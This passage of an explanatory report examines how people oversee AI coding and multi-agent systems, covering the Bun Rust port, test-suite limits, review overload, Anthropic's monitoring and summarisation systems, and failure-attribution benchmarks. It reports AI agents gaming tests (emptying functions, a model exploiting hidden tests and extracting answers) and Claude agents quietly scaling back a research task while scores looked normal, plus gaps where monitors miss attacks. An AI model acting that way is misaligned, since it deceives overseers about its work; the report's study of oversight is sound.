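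Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000 lines, which would be an excellent result if the list were nearly complete. The port already had many users by then. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had included it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. But the first stable release of the port came only on 20 August, and nobody has published a later count of regressions. Bun (2026) lists over 2,900 fixed issues in that release, and Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, lists another 166 in October, but neither total separates faults that came with the port from older ones.

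Critics also said that the developers had adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from the month of the port. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests, but this does not rule out edits. Some edits would have been right. For example, one test required Bun to give up with an error on 25,000 nested tables. The port needed less memory for each level and read them all, so it failed the test. This failure was a false alarm caused by an improvement, and the sensible response was to change the test. A list of the edited tests, with reasons, would do more to settle the dispute than the number of deleted ones.

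### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows that the program's output met the conditions its author wrote down, for one input, in one build and one environment. A suite shows this for many inputs, and under two strong assumptions it also supports an estimate for the rest. Suppose that the program fails in a share *p* of real uses, and that each test is an independent random draw from those uses. The probability that *n* tests all pass is then

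(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 60,000 passes, a tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one use in 20,000 fails. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, so a failure rate of one in 20,000 would still mean 1,100 failures a month if each download led to a single use.

Neither assumption holds for Bun. Developers write tests for situations they have thought of or that have already caused trouble, so the tests may not include odd-length text. The agents also kept changing the port until every test passed. Any program produced this way has a perfect score, even one that merely stores the expected answers. The score is good evidence about other inputs only if the agents fixed the causes of the failures, which it doesn't show.

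Even a few checks from outside the test suite are therefore valuable. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, had seen the old version leak memory. In a script that reproduced the leak, the old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the port peaked at about 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds.

A perfect score also depends on which tests are in the suite. Bun is meant to replace an older program, Node.js, and has been adding Node's tests to its own suite as it becomes able to pass them. Bun's August release passes 403 of Node's 415 tests for web connections but only 22 of 110 for the interface that debugging tools use. Bun's own suite can therefore pass completely while Bun fails 88 of Node's debugging tests.

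The port was a favourable case for judging software by tests, because the old program defined what the new one should do. Each file had an original to compare it with, and what the modules passed to one another was already defined. Agents that write new software have to agree on that themselves.

### Two modules that pass separately and fail together

Suppose two agents write a program that contacts a server and tries again if the server doesn't answer. Agent A writes the function that chooses the delay before each retry, in seconds: 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. Agent B writes the function that does the waiting, and it treats the number it receives as milliseconds. A's test checks that the third delay is 8, and B's test checks that a wait of 500 lasts half a second. Both tests pass, and together they may run every line of both functions.

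If the attempts take no time, the retries should come 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 seconds after the first failure, but in the finished program these times are in milliseconds. If the server needs 20 seconds to restart, the intended program would reach it on the fourth retry. The finished program uses up all five retries in under a tenth of a second and reports that the server is down.

A test of the two functions together can also miss this. If the test server refuses once and then answers, the first retry succeeds whichever unit the program uses. To catch the error, someone has to think to measure the time or keep the server down for a while. Agent B might also test its function with a stand-in for A's that returns 8,000, but that test can't expose B's assumption because it makes the same one. A reviewer who sees only A's changes, or only B's, has no reason to object.

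A simple remedy is to give each unit its own type. If A's function returns a value of type "seconds" and B's accepts only "milliseconds", the code won't compile until someone adds a conversion. This works like the booking form in the travel example, which made a missing airport visible. Sumner made a similar argument for Rust, that compiler errors are better feedback than a style guide that reviewers have to enforce. But the compiler can check only the assumptions written into the types. Sumner planned to split the port into about 100 packages, and any two of them can be built on conflicting assumptions about many things besides units.

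### How developers use test results

Developers know that tests are incomplete, and many rely on them anyway. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a Microsoft study, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All of them used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and found four forms of oversight work:

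- A priori control sets limits before the agent gets a task, for example with a list of things it may never delete.
- In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out a plan and divide the task into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping it if it goes off course.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished result.

Sumner did all four, but he spent far more time on monitoring than these developers, who rarely watched their agents. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and quick. Developers who caught a mistake midway found it hard to correct. One said that redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

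Most of the discussion was about reviewing code after agents had written it. The developers found agents' code hard to follow because they hadn't written it and there was a lot of it. Each correction could also change something elsewhere, so they felt they had to review everything again. Rerunning the tests takes much less effort, and several developers had come to treat a pass as a guarantee that the code was correct. One thought people could treat the source code as "a complete black box" if they took full responsibility for the tests. Another, who worked on code that other teams depended on, still read and approved every line.

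Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to check, not as laziness. That seems fair, but interviews cannot show how many defects developers miss by taking them. The interviews also took place nearly a year before the Bun port, with developers who gave agents fairly small tasks.

People often don't meet the developer's condition for the black box, which is that they take responsibility for the tests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in open-source projects. Most projects seldom accepted any change without review. Among those that did, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

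Skipping the tests during review is risky, even though a bad test can't crash the product, because it can let wrong code pass. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over $100, and an agent takes this to include orders of exactly $100. If the agent writes both the code and the test, the test will check that a $100 order gets the discount, and the wrong code will pass. Someone who reads only one of the two files would often do better to read the test.

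### When the score depends on the method

An agent may also pass a test without doing the work, as the Bun agents did when they emptied functions to make the code compile. METR (2026) found a more serious case in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

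METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's time horizon estimate for the model depended on how it treated these runs.

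| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, partly because there are too few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed runs can change the estimate greatly. When METR discarded those runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

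Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible rule for someone who wants to know what work the model will deliver. But the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. It could also be too low as a measure of ability, because the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks without cheating. METR also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR judged from other test scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

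A pass alone would have looked the same whether the run was honest or dishonest. An evaluator has to examine how the model got its result to tell them apart, and how accurately people judge traces is a separate, large question. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also seem to have been trying to game a scorer.

### More changes and less reading

Once agents write most of a project's code, reviewing it becomes the bottleneck. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical post from August 2026, Bun user Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in the project. Over the previous month, one of Bun's bots had made about 15,800 changes and Sumner had made 790.

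*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

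The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the rise. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain from AI was 1.46 times. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

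The usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But the company's code review changed a great deal. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

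A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the reviewers decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, bad changes go in and the rate stays up. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. For merged changes, the revert rate is roughly

*d* × *n* × *u*,

where *d* is the share with a serious defect, *n* is the share of those defects that somebody notices in time, and *u* is the share of noticed defects that developers handle by undoing the whole change instead of patching it. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes are defective, people notice half of the defects, and they undo half of those changes. That makes 10 reverts. If the number of defective changes doubles to 80 but people notice only a quarter of the defects, there are still 10.

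A drop in *n* is plausible when fewer people have read the code, but it would mostly affect subtle defects. Users will notice a broken login page no matter who reviewed the code. A flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a surge of changes that immediately break things, but poor evidence about slow leaks, security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues similarly see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out other problems.

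They also checked for follow-up repairs. After an AI-written change, the developer was more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but also more likely, by almost as much, to open a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, with no sign that they were busier with fixes in particular. The connection between a change and a later fix is uncertain, though, because the data didn't show whether both touched the same files.

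Even if the defect rate really was constant, the company would have 3.1 times as many defects a month, because it was making 3.1 times as many changes. The share of reverts also cannot show whether AI-written code is safer than human code, because it includes every pull request that undoes earlier code, regardless of who wrote that code.

Other companies may have changed their reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

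He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A company could also estimate *d* directly by having engineers carefully reread a random sample of merged changes. A sample of 400 would contain about 16 defective changes if the defect rate were 4%, and about 32 if the rate doubled. The engineers would miss some of them, but the company could learn that its code was getting worse without waiting for an accident or a complaint.

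## Two Anthropic systems: watching patterns and summarising summaries

Rereading a random sample suits a company's own code, but the traces of a public service contain customers' questions and documents. Anthropic supervises such activity in two ways that require people to read very little of it. For its Research feature, engineers watch the structure of runs. When Claude operates a computer for a user, another model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries.

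### Research: a lead agent and its subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web and the user's own files. A lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the search and saves the plan outside its context (the text a model can take in at once). It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent decides whether to search further. Once it has enough information, a citation agent finds the passages in the sources that support the claims in its report.

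In Anthropic's own tests, a team like this outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as an ordinary chat, so there is far more to supervise.

Users complained that the agents were "not finding obvious information". The engineers couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, picked poor sources or run into a broken tool, since all three can produce the same disappointing answer. They added tracing of complete runs to the live service, which let them diagnose the causes. Researchers are now trying to automate the search for the step at fault. The engineers also monitor what Anthropic calls decision patterns and interaction structures, but not the contents of individual conversations, which they leave out to protect users' privacy.

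Anthropic says this monitoring exposed unexpected behaviour and helped fix common failures, but doesn't say which ones. Engineers found some faults by watching simulated runs step by step, and human testers found others. The middle column below is therefore an inference about what a purely structural signal could have shown.

| Fault in early versions | Structural signal | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
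| 50 subagents for a simple question | A very large star | Rules in the prompt for the number of agents and tool calls |
| Endless searches for sources that don't exist | A very long series of calls | Guardrails against runaway agents |
| Several subagents making the same searches | Nothing unusual | Detailed task descriptions from the lead agent |
| Content farms chosen over academic papers | Nothing unusual | Advice in the prompt on judging sources |

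Even the large star is hard to interpret without seeing some content. Anthropic's rules allow one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Twelve subagents may therefore be right for one question and wasteful for another, and an overseer can't tell from the structure which question the user asked.

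The repeated searches are even harder to detect. In one run, the lead agent gave its subagents a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. If each made 12 searches, the structural record would be a star with three arms and 36 searches. A run that divided the subject perfectly could produce the same record. To tell the two runs apart, a program could count the web pages that two subagents had both opened, and engineers could read that number without seeing the pages.

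No such count would reveal that an agent was choosing content farms, sites that publish low-quality articles written to rank highly in search engines, because an agent that opens ten of them makes the same calls as one that opens ten academic papers. Human testers noticed the preference for content farms by looking at the sources.

### Changing a system while it runs

Anthropic's engineers intervened mostly by rewriting prompts. They had to test each change carefully, because a small change to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. The parts of Simon's building are not coupled in this way over short periods.

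Restarting after an error in the middle of a run would have been expensive and annoyed the user, so Anthropic built checkpoints, which are saved states from which an agent can resume. Anthropic also found that telling an agent that a tool was failing, and letting it adapt, worked surprisingly well.

Agents could be at any point in a run when a new version arrived. To avoid disrupting them, Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic gradually to the new one. Running both versions also makes structural signals more useful. If, on similar questions, the new version typically creates nine subagents and the old one creates four, the difference probably comes from the update, and engineers can stop moving traffic before most users receive it.

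These interventions mainly improved later runs. The lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. Anthropic gives no figures for how many faults its monitoring caught or missed, so its account is good evidence that the signals helped engineers debug the system, but not that a run was free of faults when the signals showed nothing unusual.

### Why a score for each interaction misses a click farm

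In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company watched for misuse. The system looks at many interactions by one user, not at a team of agents, but the method also applies to a team, with the agents' transcripts in place of the user's interactions. The supervisor's problem is much the same in both cases. There are many long records, each may look harmless, and the harm may appear only when someone considers them together.

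Their main example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating clicks from people or programs with no interest in the product. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be running a click farm or testing the website.

The usual monitor for such traffic is a classifier, a model that assigns each interaction a category or a score. Suppose it scores harm from 0 to 1 and gives any ordinary click 0.02. If a tester and a fraudster each make 300 ordinary clicks, both receive 300 scores of 0.02, so the average, the highest score and the number of scores above any threshold are the same for both. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would flag the fraudster, but it would also flag the tester and every other user who makes an ordinary click.

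No later calculation can recover the difference. A monitor needs details such as whether the 300 clicks all landed on advertisements or came from a checklist for one company's website.

Another weakness of classifiers in a new product is that developers usually train them to recognise particular harms. Anthropic expected some misuse of its computer use feature, such as spam and fraud, and had classifiers for several kinds at launch, but it also wanted to find harms that nobody had listed.

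### From interactions to a report on one user

Hierarchical summarisation keeps some of the content that a score discards. A model first reads one interaction (the whole prompt and Claude's response), which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It then writes an interaction summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used. Sumers and colleagues keep the exact instructions secret to make it harder to write prompts that mislead the summariser.

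The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user. If 300 interactions held 200,000 tokens each, they would total 60 million tokens, far too many for the model to read at once, but 300-token summaries of them would total only 90,000. The model uses the summaries to write a usage summary, which describes the user's different activities, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. For the click farm, the usage summary might describe how the user repeatedly opened pages, clicked an advertisement and left, and cite five examples.

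The model also assigns the user to a harm tier. Its instructions define each tier and give examples, but require it to flag obvious harm that the definitions don't cover as well. This led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions didn't explicitly mention.

Finally, a human reviewer reads the usage summary. If the reviewer agrees that it suggests a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The reviewer can check the cited prompts to see whether the evidence exists, but the model chose those prompts to support its own conclusion, so the random sample is needed to see whether they are typical.

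Suppose 30 of a user's 300 interactions are fraudulent and the reviewer reads 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one fraudulent interaction is about 89%. If only three are fraudulent, the chance falls to about 19%. A random sample therefore works well for checking a claim about a pattern, but it often misses rare events, so the reviewer depends on the citations to find them.

Anthropic can respond to a confirmed violation with a warning or a ban, and can train a classifier to catch the same behaviour sooner. Apart from people Anthropic knew to be testing its defences, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is somewhat reassuring about early users, but the monitor itself found these cases, so the account leaves out any harm the monitor missed.

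### How Clio differs

Hierarchical summarisation can miss harm spread over many accounts. Anthropic has another system, Clio, that looks for patterns across users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model records facts about each conversation, such as its topic. A program then turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar descriptions close together, and divides them into clusters. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, and the system arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.

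Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and a usage summary for any one account might have described ordinary marketing. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated and banned them.

Clio can miss a single user whose requests are dangerous only in combination. If the user asks about a chemical on Monday, a shipping company on Tuesday and a timer on Wednesday, Clio may put the three conversations in separate clusters of mostly innocent ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

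Clio's privacy rules make rare behaviour even harder to see. For general research, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Anthropic doesn't apply this rule when it uses Clio for safety, and a few authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to individual accounts. A cluster doesn't automatically trigger action against them.

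Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that Clio sorts conversations well by topic, but topics are usually clear from the words, and intentions are often harder to identify that way.

Clio can also expose the errors of other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they raised false alarms about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The researchers treated the model's ratings as the truth, so the comparison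 couldn't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

Anthropic has also used Clio on Research. The largest category of use was developing software systems, at 10%. This partly fills the gap left by structural signals, because engineers can learn what people want from the feature without reading anyone's questions. They still can't learn from it whether a particular answer was right.

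### What 98% means for 300 interactions

A usage summary depends on the interaction summaries beneath it, so members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared a sample of these with the original interactions. They graded each summary "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no" for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it left out nothing important). With the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% of summaries earned at least "mostly" for accuracy and 98% for completeness, which the team considered good enough for judging harm.

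If 98% of interaction summaries are complete enough, a user with 300 interactions will have about 6 summaries that leave out too much. If the errors are independent, the chance of having no such summaries is 0.98 to the power of 300, or about 0.2%. At 96% accuracy, about 12 summaries will be too inaccurate, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 200,000. A usage summary based on hundreds of interactions will therefore almost always draw on some faulty summaries.

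Six incomplete summaries out of 300 hardly matter for the click farm, since the other 294 show the same thing. They matter more if only one of the 300 interactions was dangerous. The summary of that interaction has a 2% chance of being incomplete if dangerous interactions are no harder to summarise than others. They may well be harder if the user is trying to hide something.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If the summariser always overlooked small print in screenshots, and 2% of users did work that depended on small print, all 300 summaries for each of those users would be inadequate, while everyone else would have no inadequate summaries. The average would still be 6 per user, but the chance of a user having none would be 98% instead of 0.2%. For each affected user, a reviewer would see 300 consistent summaries, all with the same omission. The published percentages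 fit both independent errors and errors concentrated in a few users.

Usage summaries are harder to check than interaction summaries. A reviewer can compare an interaction summary with one prompt and one response, but the claim that a user is running a click farm is an inference from the whole record, so checking it fully would mean reading all 300 interactions. Even then, two reviewers might disagree about the user's purpose.

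Sumers and colleagues instead tested the model against the reviewers' decisions. They compared its harm tiers with the human judgments, measured how many of its flags were right and how many violations it found, and rewrote the instructions to improve the results. They call the usage summaries highly reliable but publish no percentage for them.

The problem with this test is that a reviewer opened the underlying prompts only after agreeing that the summary suggested a violation. If a usage summary left out the harm, the reviewer would probably have closed the case, and the miss would have been recorded as a correct decision. Measuring misses would require reading the original interactions of some users whose summaries looked innocent. This would intrude on the privacy of people who had probably done nothing wrong, so it may be better to use volunteers or invented users instead.

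### Newer results from Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic later applied the method to its internal coding agents. Its February 2026 risk report described a monitor that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for over 90% of employees. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A classifier removed common false alarms, and a summarisation tool condensed the remaining transcripts. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

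In tests on transcripts of simulated attacks, the monitor flagged 91% of 187 subtle cases and did better on three smaller sets. But Anthropic had not tested the classifier that came next. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticised this kind of reporting because a later filter can discard an attack that the monitor caught. If the later stages had kept only half of the true flags, fewer than 46% of the subtle attacks would have reached a person. GovAI asked companies to publish the share that reaches human review, the share that reviewers escalate and the delay before detection.

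Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, included results for the later stages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these stages cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also dropped most of the real attacks. That would reduce 10,000 false alarms to about 54, and researchers were by then reviewing about 50 transcripts a week by hand. The reduction makes human review possible, but it also causes many real attacks to be missed. The figures cover the filters and the summarisation tool together, so they don't show how many of the misses came from the summaries. Investigators also used models to analyse the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, but there they were trying to explain a known event.

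Summaries can cover only the activity that a monitor receives. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists sampling rates that ranged from every completion with visible reasoning in the most common agent tools to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. The rate was 0.2% for internal traffic that used tools but came from outside the common agent tools. According to the blog, all the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in this traffic. At that rate, a monitor has about a 45% chance of receiving at least one of 300 calls. A sampled call may include the history of earlier ones, which helps, but a summariser can't find a pattern across runs it never receives. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built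 on its most advanced models.

### Summarising a team

With a team of agents, more often than with one user's separate requests, a mistake may show only when someone compares two transcripts, as in the travel example. A model that summarises each transcript separately has no reason to keep the word "contractor" from one or "executive" from the other. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping its word, both words survive only 64% of the time, and the usage summary can't report the conflict unless both do. It would help to instruct the summariser to record every assumption and to give it the handoffs between agents along with each transcript.

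In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an experiment in which it had trouble following a team of its own agents. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an article about the disclosure, several Claude agents were looking for training data that would seem harmless to a monitor but make a model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developers' intentions. The agents shared a notebook, and researchers followed their progress mainly through automatic scores, summaries and the datasets the agents produced.

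One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the task amounted to helping data evade safety monitoring. Although it recognised the work as legitimate research, it decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish the old ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal because the polished techniques produced datasets that the program could score.

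After three days someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook. A structural signal would probably not have helped, since agents were supposed to read and write in the notebook. A summary could have revealed the decision if the summariser had received the notebook and been told to report any change in an agent's goal. The evidence was in plain language in one shared file, so someone reading the notebook even occasionally would probably have found it sooner. Anthropic warned that such behaviour would be much harder to diagnose if agents stopped writing down their reasons.

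## Finding the agent at fault and correcting it during a run

In Anthropic's experiment, one notebook entry explained why progress had slowed, but most failures come with no such explanation. A developer can see from a wrong answer that something went wrong, but not which agent caused the problem or at which step. Researchers call the search for that agent and step "failure attribution". Anthropic's engineers did it for the Research feature by tracing complete runs. Other researchers have tested whether a language model can do the tracing, and whether signals that take less computation can prompt a correction before the run ends.

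### The earliest mistake that mattered

Suppose a user asks three agents for a company's 2024 profit margin, which is its profit divided by its revenue. The company made a profit of $3 million on revenue of $25 million, so the right answer is 12%.

| Step | Agent | Action | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Finds the 2024 profit, $3 million | No |
| 2 | Search | Looks for the 2024 revenue but copies the figure for 2014, $2 million | Yes |
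| 3 | Calculation | Divides 3 by 2 and returns 150% | No |
| 4 | Writing | Assumes that a decimal point has slipped and reports 15% | Yes |

The wrong answer first appears at step 4, but the number was already wrong when it reached the writing agent. The calculation agent had divided correctly. A developer who worked backwards from the wrong answer would find the writing agent's guess and might stop there.

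Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. In their notation, *Z*(τ) is 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if agent *i* made a mistake at step *t* of a failed run and replacing that action with a correct one would give a run with *Z* = 0. The new run keeps all the earlier steps, and the later ones can change in response to the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

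Correcting step 2 in the example gives 12%. Correcting step 4 might also have saved the run, because a careful writing agent would have sent an impossible margin back for checking. Both mistakes may be decisive, so the rule assigns the fault to the search agent at step 2, where the trouble began. But step 4 may be a better place for a repair, because a writing agent that questions impossible figures would also catch mistakes by other agents.

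The definition depends on a corrected run that nobody has seen. Agents behave differently from run to run, so even a real rerun with the right revenue could fail for another reason. Some failures also need more than one correction. If the search agent had misread the profit as well, correcting the revenue alone would still have given a wrong margin. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, although it mostly treats cases with a single step.

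An investigator also needs the right log. Wang and colleagues distinguish between logs of whole runs, logs of individual calls to models and tools, and logs of communication between agents. A log of individual calls might show the calculation agent dividing 3 by 2 without showing where the 2 came from.

### How often a model finds the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. In each run, a system tried to answer a question from GAIA or AssistantBench, two collections of practical questions for AI assistants that can use tools such as a web browser. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The other system was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, which supplied 58 runs of 5 to 130 steps.

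Three experts labelled the agent at fault and the decisive step in each run. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Sometimes they had to visit the same websites as an agent to tell whether it had overlooked information or the information wasn't there. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled those by discussion, so the labels are careful opinions about what would have rescued each run.

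The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole trace and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read the trace one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake. In binary search, it chose the half of the trace that seemed to contain the mistake, then half of that, and so on until one step remained. The table averages results from tests in which the model had the right answer to the user's question and tests in which it didn't.

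| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, generated systems | Exact step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole run at once was the best way to identify the agent at fault, but on the short runs it was worse than guessing at identifying the exact step. The step-by-step method identified the step more often, though on the short runs it barely beat a random guess.

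The step-by-step method is inherently weaker on long runs because any false alarm ends the search. Suppose the model always recognises the decisive mistake but also wrongly flags 5% of good steps. It reaches a mistake at step 6 with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, but a mistake at step 30 with probability 0.95<sup>29</sup>, or only 23%. All three methods did worse on longer traces, which are the ones a person would most like to avoid reading, and they almost never identified the exact step of the mistake in traces of 93 steps or more.

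Combining methods raised the model's step accuracy on Magentic-One slightly, from 7.9% to 12.3%. The model first named an agent from the whole trace, then checked only that agent's steps one by one. This used 70% more tokens than checking every agent's steps.

An approximate answer may be enough for a developer who plans to read part of the trace anyway. When GPT-4o read the whole trace at once, it picked a step within five of the one labelled as the mistake in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. In a run of 100 steps, a developer who checked the predicted step and the five on either side would read up to 11 steps, with a better than even chance that the mistake was elsewhere.

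The model's verdicts were also more useful when combined across runs. Across the 58 Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly picked the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. Developers could use this to decide which agent to improve first, even though the verdict on any single run might be wrong. But the result covers only one system, and a method that tended to blame the web-browsing agent whatever happened in the run would have picked the same agent.

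### Newer scores and what they can be compared with

Rafi and colleagues' method, FALAT, is meant to separate the source of an error from the steps that pass it on. A model first describes how the task should go, using the task, the agents' roles and the wrong answer, but not the steps the agents took. It then summarises the trace at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps. For each pair of suspicious steps, it labels how the later one relates to the earlier one, such as building on it, correcting it or introducing a new error. In the margin example, the 150% at step 3 builds on the revenue from step 2, so the method shifts suspicion back to step 2.

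FALAT drops suspect steps whose effects never reached the final answer and keeps up to three of the rest. The model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed, and chooses the earliest one that would have. It then compares this step with up to two steps on either side. FALAT doesn't rerun anything, so the model, like the human experts, has to predict how the corrected run would have gone.

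On the generated systems, FALAT's best results were 68.0% for the agent and 46.0% for the exact step. On Magentic-One they were 73.0% and 29.1%. These are large improvements on the 2025 results, but the 29.1% comes from only 58 runs. It represents about 17 runs, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. FALAT's lead over AgenTracer, an older method that scored 20.7%, is about five runs, and Rafi and colleagues took AgenTracer's score from another paper. Their comparison with another method, CHIEF, is stronger because they ran both methods on the same models. With DeepSeek V3.2, FALAT found the exact step in 29.1% of Magentic-One runs and CHIEF in 10.3%.

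Much of FALAT's advantage disappears if answers within five steps of the error count as correct. By that measure, FALAT found between 43% and 53% of the Magentic-One errors, depending on the model, while GPT-4o had found 43% in 2025 just by reading the whole trace. FALAT's extra work therefore helps most when someone needs the exact step, for example so that a program can correct it.

Summaries helped FALAT find the faulty step. When Rafi and colleagues removed the three levels of detail and tested the rest with GPT-5.4-Mini, step accuracy fell by 10 points on the generated systems and 5 on Magentic-One, more than when they removed any other part. Unlike a supervisor who sees only a summary, FALAT keeps the original steps and checks possible faults against them.

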